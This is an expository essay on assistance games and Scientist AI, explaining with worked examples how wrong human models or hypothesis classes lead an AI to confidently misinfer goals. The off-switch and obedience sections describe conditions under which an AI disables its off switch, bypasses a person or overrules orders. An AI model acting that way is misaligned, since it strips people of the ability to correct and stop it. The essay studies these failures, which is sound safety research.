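# Wrong models of human rationality and wrong hypothesis classes: how assistance games and Scientist AI fail

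## Two Bayesian designs and what a wrong model does to them

Assistance games and Scientist AI are two proposals for making advanced AI systems safe. Because nobody can write down in full what humans want or what counts as harm, both designs leave the AI uncertain and let it learn. In an assistance game, an AI works for a person whose goals it does not know and infers those goals from what the person does. Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is a system without goals of its own that estimates probabilities, including the probability that a planned action will cause harm. Both designs use Bayesian inference, which works only as well as the model it is given.

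Bayesian inference is a method for revising degrees of belief in the light of evidence. It begins with a list of candidate explanations. Each explanation h has a prior probability P(h), a measure of how plausible it is before any data come in, and each assigns a probability to the data D, called the likelihood, P(D | h). Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

P(h | D) = P(h) × P(D | h) ÷ (the sum of the same product over every explanation on the list)

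The result is the posterior probability of h. An explanation with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the data. The division makes the posteriors add up to one, so an explanation can get nearly all the probability simply because everything else on the list fits the data worse.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formally defined the assistance game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which is also their name for the game. A person and an AI act in a shared world that moves through a series of states. At each step, both see the current state, choose an action, and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which is drawn at random at the start from a prior that both players know, but only the person sees its value. The reward class is the set of values θ can take, which represent all the reward functions the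 AI considers possible.

The AI therefore always aims to get as much reward as possible for this person, while it learns more about what earns that reward. This differs from copying the person's goals. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that, for the best joint play, the AI needs to remember only the current state and its current posterior over θ, so whatever it learns about the person affects its actions only through that posterior.

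To compute its posterior over θ, the AI needs a human model, which gives the probability of each action if the person's reward is θ. The paper's toy example, about office supplies, shows the model's role. The person can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. Afterwards the AI can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the AI assumes that she makes two staples whenever θ is below a third, one of each when θ is between a third and two thirds, and two paperclips otherwise. If she makes two staples, the AI's posterior is spread evenly between 0 and a third, with a mean of a sixth, and its best response is to make 90 staples. If the AI had assumed instead that she makes two staples whenever θ is below a half, the same person making the same choice would have led to a mean of a quarter.

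Fixed cut-offs like these leave no room for slips, so most work on inferring rewards uses a noisy rule. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value:

P(a | θ) = exp(β Q(a; θ)) ÷ Σ exp(β Q(a′; θ)), with the sum over all available actions a′

Here Q(a; θ) is the value of action a to someone whose reward is θ, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best action more reliably. If one of two options is better by one unit of value, a person with β = 1 takes it about 73 per cent of the time, and a person with β = 5 more than 99 per cent of the time. The more value a mistake loses, the rarer it is under this rule, which sounds about right for people. But for any β above zero, the better option is always the more probable one, so the rule cannot represent a systematic error,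 such as consistently choosing the worse of two options.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a navigation task in which a demonstrator steered a robot across a grid and the robot then steered alone. They varied β, which sets how close to optimal the robot expects the demonstrator to be. The robot did best at an intermediate value, where it assumed some noise in the demonstrator's moves. With β near zero, it treats every move as random and learns nothing. With a very large β, it expects the same best route under many different rewards, so it cannot tell those rewards apart.

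A human model can also fail for reasons other than human weakness. In the office supplies example, suppose the AI assumes that the person makes whatever is worth most to her on her own turn, and her θ is 0.49. Two staples would be worth 1.02 to her, and one of each would be worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the AI to make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, whereas one of each would lead it to make 50 of both, worth 50. So she makes one of each, giving up 0.02 on her turn to gain 4.1 on the AI's, which breaks the rule the AI assumed she follows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach well over ones that look optimal.

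### Why an uncertain AI has a reason to accept a stop order

Most goal-driven systems have a reason to resist shutdown, since a system that is off cannot reach its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when an AI in an assistance game would lack that reason, and reduces the question to one decision. The AI is considering an action worth U to the person, but it does not know U. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch.

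For example, suppose the AI thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Now suppose the person knows U and decides rationally. If the AI waits, she permits the action in the good case and stops it in the bad case, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The AI therefore does better by letting her decide whether to switch it off, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

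In general, if the person is rational, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the larger of 0 and the average of U. It is strictly more whenever the AI gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the familiar theorem that free information never has negative expected value. Here the information is the stop order, from which the AI learns that the action is bad, so an AI working for the person has no reason to take it.

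Waiting can benefit the AI only if the AI is uncertain about U and the person's choice depends on U. If the AI is sure that U is +10, it gains nothing by waiting, and it does worse on average if there is any chance that the person presses the switch by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is optimal for an AI certain of the reward only if the person is perfectly rational. If her choice is unrelated to U, waiting is never better than the better of the other two options.

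Real people lie somewhere between the rational chooser and the lightning. For a Boltzmann-rational person, the probability of letting the action proceed is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−βU)). (The paper writes the rule with the inverse parameter, so its β grows with noise.) Put β = 0.1 into the example above and waiting is worth about 5.4, still more than the 4 from acting at once. Halve β to 0.05 and waiting drops to about 3.9. The AI now does better, by its own calculation, to bypass the person. When the AI's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting has a neat form:

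advantage of waiting = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

In this formula, π(U) is the probability that the person permits the action, π′ is the slope of that curve, and C is the event that she overrules the AI's best guess. The first term grows with the AI's uncertainty and with how closely her choices track U. The second is the loss from overruling the AI if her decision were unrelated to U. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so nobody would want the car to offer the child an off switch.

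That conclusion is sensible for toddlers. But the calculation uses the β in the AI's model of the human, so an AI that models a competent adult as a toddler will reach the same conclusion about the adult. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a misspecified model to future work. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a variant where the person first sends the AI a signal about her preferences. If she is fully rational, the AI never disables the switch. If she is boundedly rational, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

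### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI, a two-part system that applies Bayes' rule to the world at large. A world model generates theories that could explain the observed data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions of the form "how probable is Y, given X?". The system has no persistent goals, keeps no memory between questions, and outputs only a probability.

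An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), gives the mathematics. It defines a theory as a full probability distribution over observations, one complete candidate account of how the data arise. A theory's posterior is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability it assigns to each observation in turn. The hypothesis class is the set of theories with a prior above zero. In the 2025 proposal, each additional bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. The class includes theories of any length, because Bengio and colleagues want it to be as expressive as possible.

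To answer a question, the system averages the predictions of all the theories, weighted by their posteriors. Suppose there are three theories, with posteriors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the probability of harm from some action is 1, 2 and 50 per cent under them respectively. The average is 6.2 per cent, whereas a system that used only the most probable theory would report 1 per cent. The 2025 paper's main safety argument for the Bayesian approach is that averaging preserves such warnings, while ordinary training can settle more or less arbitrarily on one of several equally good explanations and discard the one that predicts disaster.

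The most direct safety use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail. Another AI proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action leads to harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 5 per cent, the guardrail blocks the action if it uses the averaged estimate above, but allows it if it uses the single-theory estimate. A more cautious check replaces the average with a harm bound taken from the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. What counts as harm may be ambiguous, so the design also includes this uncertainty by using theories that interpret the safety rule differently.

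No computer can sum over every possible theory, so Bengio and colleagues plan to train neural networks to output approximate posteriors and predictions directly, a technique called amortized inference. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero, the organisation building the system, describe a more recent layout in *The Scientist AI*, in which one component freely proposes hypotheses and arguments and a second, neutral component only estimates probabilities. They write that the work is under way and that much remains to be done.

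### What happens when the truth is not on the list

A learning problem is realizable if the hypothesis class contains the process that generates the data. Otherwise, the class is misspecified.

Bengio and colleagues show in their 2024 paper that the posterior of the true theory tends to one if its prior is above zero, the theories are all distinct and countable in number, and the observations are independent draws from the same distribution. After some finite number of observations, the true theory remains the most probable one. The theorem depends on realizability, meaning that the true theory is among those considered. A coin example shows what can happen when it is not.

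A coin lands heads half the time. The learner's class holds two theories: A, under which the probability of heads is 0.4, and B, under which it is 0.7. Both have a prior of one half. The learner sees 100 flips, 50 of them heads. Under theory A, each head has probability 0.4 and each tail 0.6, so the whole sequence has probability 0.4^50 × 0.6^50, which is 0.24^50. Under theory B it is 0.7^50 × 0.3^50, or 0.21^50. The priors are equal and cancel, so the posterior odds for A against B are

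(0.24 ÷ 0.21)^50 ≈ 794 to 1

The learner gives theory A a probability of about 99.9 per cent, even though theory A is false. Both theories give the exact sequence of 100 flips a very low probability, as any theory would, but Bayes' rule compares the theories only with each other.

More data make the learner surer of A, even though A is false. After 1,000 flips with 500 heads, the odds for A are about 10^29 to 1. The learner's forecasts also become less accurate. Before the first flip, its averaged prediction for heads was 0.55, halfway between its two theories and 0.05 off. After 100 flips, the prediction is 0.40, which is 0.10 off. Accuracy fell because the initial average happened to be closer to the truth than either theory.

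Another learner also considers the true theory, C, which gives heads a probability of 0.5, but assigns it a prior of only one in a thousand. After the same 100 flips, this learner still strongly favours A and gives C only about 1.5 per cent. But C overtakes A after roughly 300 evenly split flips, and after 1,000 it is more than a million times as probable as A. The small prior delays the learner's move to C but doesn't prevent it, as a prior of zero would.

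The quantity that decides the race between false theories is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a theory τ and a true process P*, it is the average log-likelihood that the theory loses per observation against the truth:

KL(P* ‖ P_τ) = E[log P*(z) − log P_τ(z)], averaged over observations z that the true process generates

For the coin, using natural logarithms, theory A loses 0.0204 per flip and theory B loses 0.0872. The gap of 0.0668 per flip adds up to the logarithm of 794 over 100 flips. From here on, "the closest theory" means the member of the class with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, which here is A. B would be ahead after 100 flips if 56 or more were heads, which happens about one time in seven with a fair coin, but A pulls ahead in the long run.

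Statisticians have known the general result for sixty years. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied large-sample posteriors without assuming that the model is correct. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, showed that the posterior piles up near the points in the prior's support with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and did so for very large classes as well as for simple ones. In 2012 the same two statisticians worked out the shape of the pile. As Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, recounts, under regularity conditions the posterior still approaches a bell curve that narrows as data accumulate, but the curve has its centre at the closest parameter, and its width no longer matches the real sampling error. A narrow posterior is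 therefore poor evidence that the model is right. Jewson adds that in ordinary parametric models a bad prior fades as the sample grows, whereas more data generally do not cure a wrong likelihood. (Repairs exist, such as giving the data less weight in the update.)

The result comes with conditions. In *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) show by example that the posterior may not concentrate near the closest distribution even when the prior puts some weight there, which is the usual requirement. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) lists the assumptions behind the 2012 theorem, including that the posterior already concentrates at a suitable rate, which can take work to verify.

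There may also be more than one closest theory. Berk showed that the posterior may then concentrate on a set of several points without ever converging within it. If the coin-learner's two theories are instead 0.4 and 0.6, both are equally far from a fair coin, and the odds between them depend on the running difference between tails and heads. Each surplus tail multiplies the odds for 0.4 by 1.5. After 100 flips a difference of ten is typical, which gives odds of about 58 to 1 for one theory or the other. As the flips continue, the learner will swing endlessly between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

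The "closest" theory is the one with the lowest KL divergence from the truth, which measures average fit over the data that come in. If a theory calls an event impossible and the event happens, the loss is infinite and the theory is ruled out. If the theory merely understates the probability of a rare event, the loss is tiny. Suppose something happens once in 10,000 observations and a theory puts it at once in a million. The theory loses about 0.00036 per observation, less than a fiftieth of what theory A loses on the coin. So the closest theory in a class may predict almost everything well and still give a probability a hundred times too low for the event that a guardrail is there to catch. The theorem also allows the closest theory to be accurate about that event and wrong about something harmless.

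### Where each design can be wrong

In an assistance game, the AI explains a person's behaviour by combining a candidate goal from the reward class with a human model, which predicts how someone with that goal would behave. Either the reward class or the human model can be wrong while the other is right.

Suppose a woman prefers apples to cake by one unit of value, but her canteen puts the cake at eye level and she takes it on 60 of 100 days. The AI's reward class has two members, "prefers apples by one unit" and "prefers cake by one unit", with equal priors, and its human model is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Under that model, an apple-lover takes cake on 27 per cent of days and a cake-lover on 73 per cent. Each cake day therefore multiplies the odds for "prefers cake" by e, about 2.7, and each apple day divides them by e. After 60 cake days and 40 apple days, the odds are e^20, or roughly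 485 million to 1, for the wrong answer. The reward class included her true reward, and only the human model was false, because it cannot represent someone who reliably leans towards the worse option. By the off-switch arithmetic, an AI this sure of her tastes has almost nothing to gain from waiting for her to object.

A wrong β does less obvious damage. How often a person picks the better of two options depends only on β multiplied by the difference in value between them. An AI that assumes β = 5 for someone whose real β is 1 will therefore conclude that she cares a fifth as much as she does. It will get the order of her preferences right but may still give them up for too little in return.

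The reward class can also fail on its own, even if the rule linking goals to choices is exactly right. Suppose the same woman likes apples best and chooses without any systematic bias, but avoids this canteen's apples because of how the supplier treats its workers. If every reward in the class concerns taste alone, her actual goal is missing from it, so the AI will infer that she likes cake and keep serving it to her in places where she has no objection to the apples.

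Scientist AI's theories of the world include people and the candidate interpretations of what counts as harm, so it has no separate human model and no reward class of this kind. It can go wrong if every theory in its hypothesis class is false, and a false picture of human behaviour is only one of many ways that could happen.

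## The case that assistance tolerates an imperfect human model

The AI misread the woman in the canteen because its human model left out people's tendency to choose items from the eye-level shelf. Defenders of assistance games accept that every human model leaves something out, but argue that an AI can still serve a person well if the omissions are harmless. Much of their work has gone into identifying which omissions are harmless.

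### Obeying an order or serving its purpose

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied an assistance game in which a person tells a robot which action to take at each step, and the robot either complies or does something else. An action's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The weights, θ, represent the person's preferences, and the robot has to infer them from her orders. The robot's action at one step doesn't affect the next, so it never has a reason to try something just to learn from it.

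Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the order. The autonomy advantage is the average extra reward the robot earns compared with a robot that always obeys. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee by one unit of reward and gives his orders by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. He asks for tea on 73 per cent of mornings and mistakenly asks for coffee on the rest. A robot that has learned his preference brings tea every morning. Its obedience is 0.73, and its autonomy advantage is 0.27 units a morning, all of it from the mornings when it disobeys.

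Milli and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that the optimal robot's advantage is at least zero at every step. Because the reward is a weighted sum, an action's expected reward depends only on the posterior mean of the weights, and the optimal robot picks the action with the highest reward under that mean. The ordered action is one of the candidates, so the robot's choice is at least as good in expectation. They also prove that the optimal robot always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. With anyone else, blind obedience gives up some value. The more error-prone the person, the more the robot can eventually gain by using its own judgement, although it learns more slowly from noisier orders.

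The theorem takes its expectation over the robot's own posterior, so it holds only if the prior and the human model are right. Milli and colleagues acknowledged that with a wrong model, "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret". The rest of their paper is about which wrong models cause that regret.

### A wrong β and a wrong list of features

A robot need not compute a full posterior. It can use a maximum-likelihood estimate instead, which is the single θ that makes the orders so far most probable. Theorem 5 states that a maximum-likelihood robot takes the same actions whatever β it assumes, if the person is Boltzmann-rational. Write φ(a) for the features of action a. The probability of ordering a is then proportional to

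exp(β θ·φ(a))

As in the canteen, behaviour reveals only the product of β and the values. If the best-fitting product is η, a robot that assumes a rationality of β′ estimates the weights as η ÷ β′. Dividing all the weights by the same positive number does not change which action has the highest total, so the robot acts exactly as it would have with the right β. (The paper writes the rule with the inverse parameter, but the argument is the same.)

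The Bayes-optimal robot lacks this protection because it already has a prior over the size of the weights. Suppose a robot is choosing between X and Y, and believes there is a 0.8 probability that X is better by one unit and a 0.2 probability that Y is. The person orders Y. If the robot assumes β = 1, her order divides the odds for X by e, from 4 to about 1.5, and the robot overrules her. If it assumes β = 2, the order divides the odds by e², to about 0.54, and the robot obeys. A maximum-likelihood robot brings Y in both cases, because an order for Y is more probable if Y is better.

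Milli and colleagues prove a more general version of that last point. The maximum-likelihood robot obeys its first order as long as some reward in its class would make the ordered action the best one. (They cap the size of the weights, because otherwise the estimate grows without limit.) A robot that uses the posterior mean may overrule even a first order. They conclude that maximum likelihood, though cruder, may be safer, because the robot starts by obeying and doesn't need a good estimate of how often people err.

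That counts in favour of assistance, but it applies more narrowly than it seems to. An assistance game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it uses the posterior, so the protection applies to a substitute for the original design. The rescaling argument also holds only if every relevant value is inferred from the person's orders. If the robot infers how much she values comfort but reads the price of electricity off a meter, a wrong β still distorts the trade-off between them.

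Milli and colleagues used simulations to study errors in the reward class. They drew the weights and features at random, with ten actions, ten features, and β = 0.5 in the convention used here. Some maximum-likelihood robots had extra features that the person did not care about, and others lacked features that she did care about. The robots with extra features obeyed more often than they would have with the correct features, but they still eventually reached the largest possible advantage because their class contained the true reward, with weights of zero on the extras. The robots with missing features obeyed less often than they should have. Some had a negative advantage, so the person would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed.

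A robot that is missing a feature can mistake a sensible order for an error. Suppose a woman tells her robot to take the longer road because it passes her mother's house. If the robot's only features are time and fuel, it can explain her order only as a mistake or a wish to waste both. Extra features have the opposite effect, since they give the robot more ways to explain an order. The practical advice from 2017 was therefore to give the robot too many features rather than too few, and Milli and colleagues added a simple test for missing ones. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar problem in robots that learn from physical corrections. Even methods that track uncertainty fail when the person's objective is outside the robot's set, because they estimate which candidate is correct without checking whether any of them is.

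### Which errors leave the best policy intact

Theorem 5 covers a person who is Boltzmann-rational, with only β in doubt. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) covers human models that can be wrong in any way. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward from observed behaviour, is the inference step of an assistance game taken alone. Skalse and Abate assumed unlimited data, so that any mistake comes from the model, and set two standards of success. Under the weaker one, the inferred reward must have the same best policies as the true reward, where a policy is a rule for acting in every state. Under the stricter one, it must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

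By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model recovers the best policies from anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action more often than any other. The person's mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. She may even make serious mistakes more often than minor ones, contrary to the Boltzmann rule. The woman in the canteen narrowly fails this condition, because she takes the worse option on 60 days out of 100. If the shelf had led her to take the cake on only 45 days, the AI would have correctly inferred that she prefers apples.

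By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β. This limit matters whenever the AI can't use the best policy and has to choose between second-best ones. Still, the Boltzmann model does much better than assuming that people act optimally, which tolerates no error by either standard. So a designer gains a good deal just by allowing for some noise, even if the noise has the wrong shape.

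Skalse and Abate prove that nearly all natural human models lose even the weaker guarantee if the AI is wrong about the discount factor or the transition dynamics. The discount factor, γ, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, and the transition dynamics are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another.

The proof for the discount factor relies on the known fact that some changes to the reward do not affect behaviour, so reward inference cannot detect them. One such change gives every state s a score Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run, the discounted additions cancel except for the score of the starting state. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so behaviour stays the same. With any other discount factor, the additions no longer cancel, and rewards that fit the data equally well then have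 different best policies.

An AI that assumes the wrong discount factor can also infer the wrong values. Suppose a man can watch television now, which is worth 7 to him, or cook a meal that is worth 10 but takes five time steps. His discount factor is 0.9, so the meal is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.9 when he decides, and he usually watches television. An AI that assumes a factor of 0.99 infers from his choices that the meal itself is worth only 5.9 / 0.99⁵ ≈ 6.2. Even if it could serve the meal at once, it would leave him watching television, although he would much rather eat.

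Skalse and Abate point out that these negative results require an exact match. If the assumed discount factor is close to the real one, they expect the inferred reward to lead to similar policies, but they do not prove this. Restricting the class of possible rewards may also remove the problem. For instance, if only one transition in the environment earns any reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are best.

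### How quickly the reward goes wrong

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a slightly wrong human model leads to a slightly wrong reward. They measured the model's error as the KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, and the reward's error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. Their AI inferred the reward by maximum likelihood, and they assumed that a single reward fit the data best.

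Theorem 2 shows that a slightly wrong human model can lead the AI to infer a badly wrong reward. It applies to any problem with continuous actions, any assumed human model and any set of observed actions. However small a divergence one allows, there is a possible person within that divergence of the model whose reward the AI gets wrong by a squared error of more than half the largest possible between two rewards in the class. The observed actions are the ones this person is most likely to take, so the error does not depend on unusual behavior.

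Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers are good for the person, and the AI assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational. She is, except that when low numbers are good for her, she wildly overrates a tiny interval around one particular high number. The AI happens to see her pick that number and infers that she wants high numbers. The interval can be so narrow that her choice probabilities hardly differ from those the AI's model predicts. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the person must overrate exactly the number the AI observes, while nearby numbers outside the interval have no special appeal for her.

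Theorem 3 rules out such people and gets a much better result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average KL divergence

The divergence is averaged over the states that the person actually visits. The constant c comes from assuming strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameter, curves downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. An action that becomes less likely as the parameter rises therefore cannot become more likely again as it rises further. For example, once someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate should not send them back to vanilla. Because of this curvature, moving the estimate a distance d away from the best fit lowers the average log-likelihood by at least (c ÷ 2) × d². A human model that is only slightly wrong changes the average log-likelihood only slightly,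 so it cannot move the estimate far.

The canteen example shows why defenders find this encouraging. Suppose the AI's reward class now includes preferences of any strength. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, taking the cake on 60 per cent of days fits a preference for cake of 0.4 units. The woman actually prefers apples by 1 unit, so the shelf has added 1.4 units to the cake's appeal. An AI whose human model included only half of that effect would infer that she prefers apples by 0.3 units. It would underestimate her preference but still bring her the right food. A designer may therefore need only a rough estimate of how shelves affect people.

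The bound is weaker when c is smaller, and c can be very small. For a choice between two options under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, c is at most 0.25, so the multiplier 2 ÷ c is at least 8. If the difference in value could be as large as 5 units, c drops to about 0.007 and the multiplier rises to about 300. Someone who nearly always picks the better option reveals little about how much better it is, so a small error in the human model can lead to a large error in the inferred strength of the preference.

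Hong and colleagues also put an upper limit on the divergence itself for two common biases: a false belief about what actions lead to, and short-sightedness, modelled as a discount factor that is too low. Both limits grow in proportion to the size of the bias, which softens Skalse and Abate's finding that no error of either kind is safe. But with five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.98, the limit for false beliefs is 25,000 times the size of the error. The result still guarantees that the damage disappears as the belief approaches the truth, but it guarantees little about a belief that is 1 per cent off.

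In their experiments, the errors were far milder. They simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping, or who were short-sighted, in three small grid worlds that each had a valuable but dangerous goal and a safe, modest one. They also used a lunar-lander game in which the AI had to infer where the landing pad was from simulated players who misjudged the thrusters or were still learning. In each case, the reward error stayed small when the divergence was small.

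For the last test, Hong and colleagues collected games from ten people in their own research community at Berkeley and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually shifted the AI's human model from near-optimal play towards this imitation, the AI inferred the position of the pad more and more accurately. This is useful evidence that real mistakes need not be adversarial. But the test was an easy one, because the AI had only one unknown number to infer and its human model moved in a straight line towards the right answer.

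Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to Hong and colleagues' use of distance between parameters as a measure of harm. They argue that doubling every reward moves the parameters a long way without changing any decision, while two very small rewards can be close together and rank every policy in opposite orders. They add that a single best-fitting reward rarely exists in practice, and that Hong and colleagues left open whether strong log-concavity normally holds. Hong and colleagues themselves describe a simple grid where it fails, because going up is best for low and high values of the parameter but not for those in between. Using a distance based on how rewards rank policies, Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

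Both groups can be right, since one describes what can happen and the other describes what happens under extra conditions. Nobody has shown that people meet those conditions in the situations where an assistant would matter most. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when log-concavity fails could unknowingly get a catastrophically bad inference.

### Which assumption is safer to get wrong

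If the human model will be wrong anyway, its designer can at least choose the direction of the error. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examined whether a robot should assume that a person is literal or pedagogic. A literal person does what is best for her goal. A pedagogic person chooses actions that teach the robot what her goal is, like the office worker who made one staple and one paperclip to show that she wanted some of each.

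In the paper's example, a person walks across a park where the pavement is always allowed, and a robot has to infer whether the grass is too. If the grass is allowed, a literal person uses either surface half the time, whereas a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts with equal priors and sees the person keep to the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it gives a probability of two thirds to the grass being forbidden. If it assumes she is pedagogic, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. When she is in fact literal and the grass is allowed, this second assumption makes the robot certain of something false because she happened to choose the pavement. The opposite mistake, treating a pedagogic person as literal, only leaves the robot less certain than it could be.

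Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every game where the person and the robot share a payoff. A literal robot with a pedagogic person always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The proof compares each pair with a literal robot and a literal person. Swapping in a pedagogic robot cannot improve on that all-literal pair, because the literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal person. A person who starts teaching a literal robot does so because it works at least as well as not teaching, so that pair does at least as well as the all-literal one.

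They then tested the idea on existing data from 60 online participants, who moved through a grid in which each of three tile colours was either safe or dangerous. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would share in the learner's points. As predicted, robots did significantly worse when they read literal people as teachers than when they read teachers literally. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the one that assumed teaching even with people who were trying to teach, but that difference was not statistically significant.

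Part of the reason was that people teach inconsistently. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of those who had a reason to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's barely changed. But with 90 per cent accuracy, the pedagogic robot should still have beaten the literal one. The real participants must therefore have departed from the model in other ways, which the literal robot also handled better.

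A more accurate human model does not necessarily solve the problem. Milli and Dragan tried one that mixed the two kinds of behaviour. It predicted people's moves much better, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They also prove that a model can predict behaviour better and infer goals worse. Their example has two goals and nine observations. The first model matches the observed frequencies exactly, but it gives the correct goals for all nine observations a joint probability of 0.125, against 0.148 for the less accurate second model. The first does worse because the prior treats the two goals as equally common when one occurs twice as often, and the second model's error happens to offset the error in the prior.

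Hong and colleagues' theorem shows that refining the human model lowers an upper bound on the error in the inferred reward. The error itself can still rise within that bound, because fixing one mistake in the model can expose another that the first had been cancelling out. The theorem therefore doesn't fully support their claim that refining the model will steadily improve the inferred reward.

The literal assumption has a drawback of its own, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) illustrates with building blocks. A person and a robot each have one block left to place, either on top of the structure or at the side. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. If the person wants A, she must start at the side. If she wants B, a literal person is equally likely to start with either placement. Suppose the robot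 gives A a prior probability of 0.2. When she places her block at the side, a robot that makes the literal assumption raises that probability to only a third, so it puts its own block on top and completes B. Starting on top would rule out A, so she has no move that gets her A, however rational the robot believes her to be.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that she is signalling which shape she wants. If she wanted B, she would have started on top, since that is the clearer sign, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean A. One move removes the robot's uncertainty, and she can get either shape whatever the robot believed at first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore reply to Milli and Dragan that a robot that looks for signals responds more to what people do, and so leaves them more in control, even if its model is inaccurate.

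The method assumes a lot about the person. She must know the robot's prior, and the formal result also assumes she is perfectly rational. Signalling must carry no penalty for her, and every goal must have its own signal. She also has to work out the convention by imagining a literal robot that sometimes departs from its best guess. This gives her a reason to prefer the clearer move, but often a very slight one that an ordinary person may not notice, even though a perfect reasoner would act on it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their results by calculation on the block example and report no trials with people.

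By their own numbers, the signal-reading robot does worse than a literal one if the assumption fails. Each correctly placed block earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point. If goals occur at the rate given by the prior of 0.2, the signal-reading robot and a person who signals always earn the full 2 points. A literal robot averages 1.6 points whether or not the person signals. If she just builds, the signal-reading robot averages 1.2, because half the people who want B start at the side and the robot infers that they want A. In this game, the signal-reading robot outscores the literal one on average only if more than half of people deliberately signal.

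## The case that a wrong human model undoes deference

The results in favour of assistance all assume something about how a person's goals lead to her choices. Some assume, for example, that she picks the best action more often than any other, and others that she behaves much as the AI's human model predicts. Critics argue that observing her behaviour cannot confirm such an assumption, and that if it is false, the AI may confidently overrule the person it is trying to serve.

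### One behaviour, two opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person's behaviour into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns any reward function into a policy. Her behaviour is then p(R). The planner is the human model, and it contains all her skill, bias and carelessness. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the AI knows what she would do in every possible situation, so it can predict her perfectly and has nothing more to learn by watching her. It only has to work out which planner and reward function produced her behaviour.

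It can't. Consider a man who plays strong chess. The obvious explanation is that he wants to win and chooses moves that help him do so. But perhaps he wants to lose, and is so perverse that he always chooses the move that serves his goal worst. Both explanations predict every move he will ever make. In symbols, write −p for the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If this planner receives the reversed reward, the minus signs cancel:

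−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

An AI that believes he wants to win will suggest good moves, and one that believes he wants to lose will suggest blunders.

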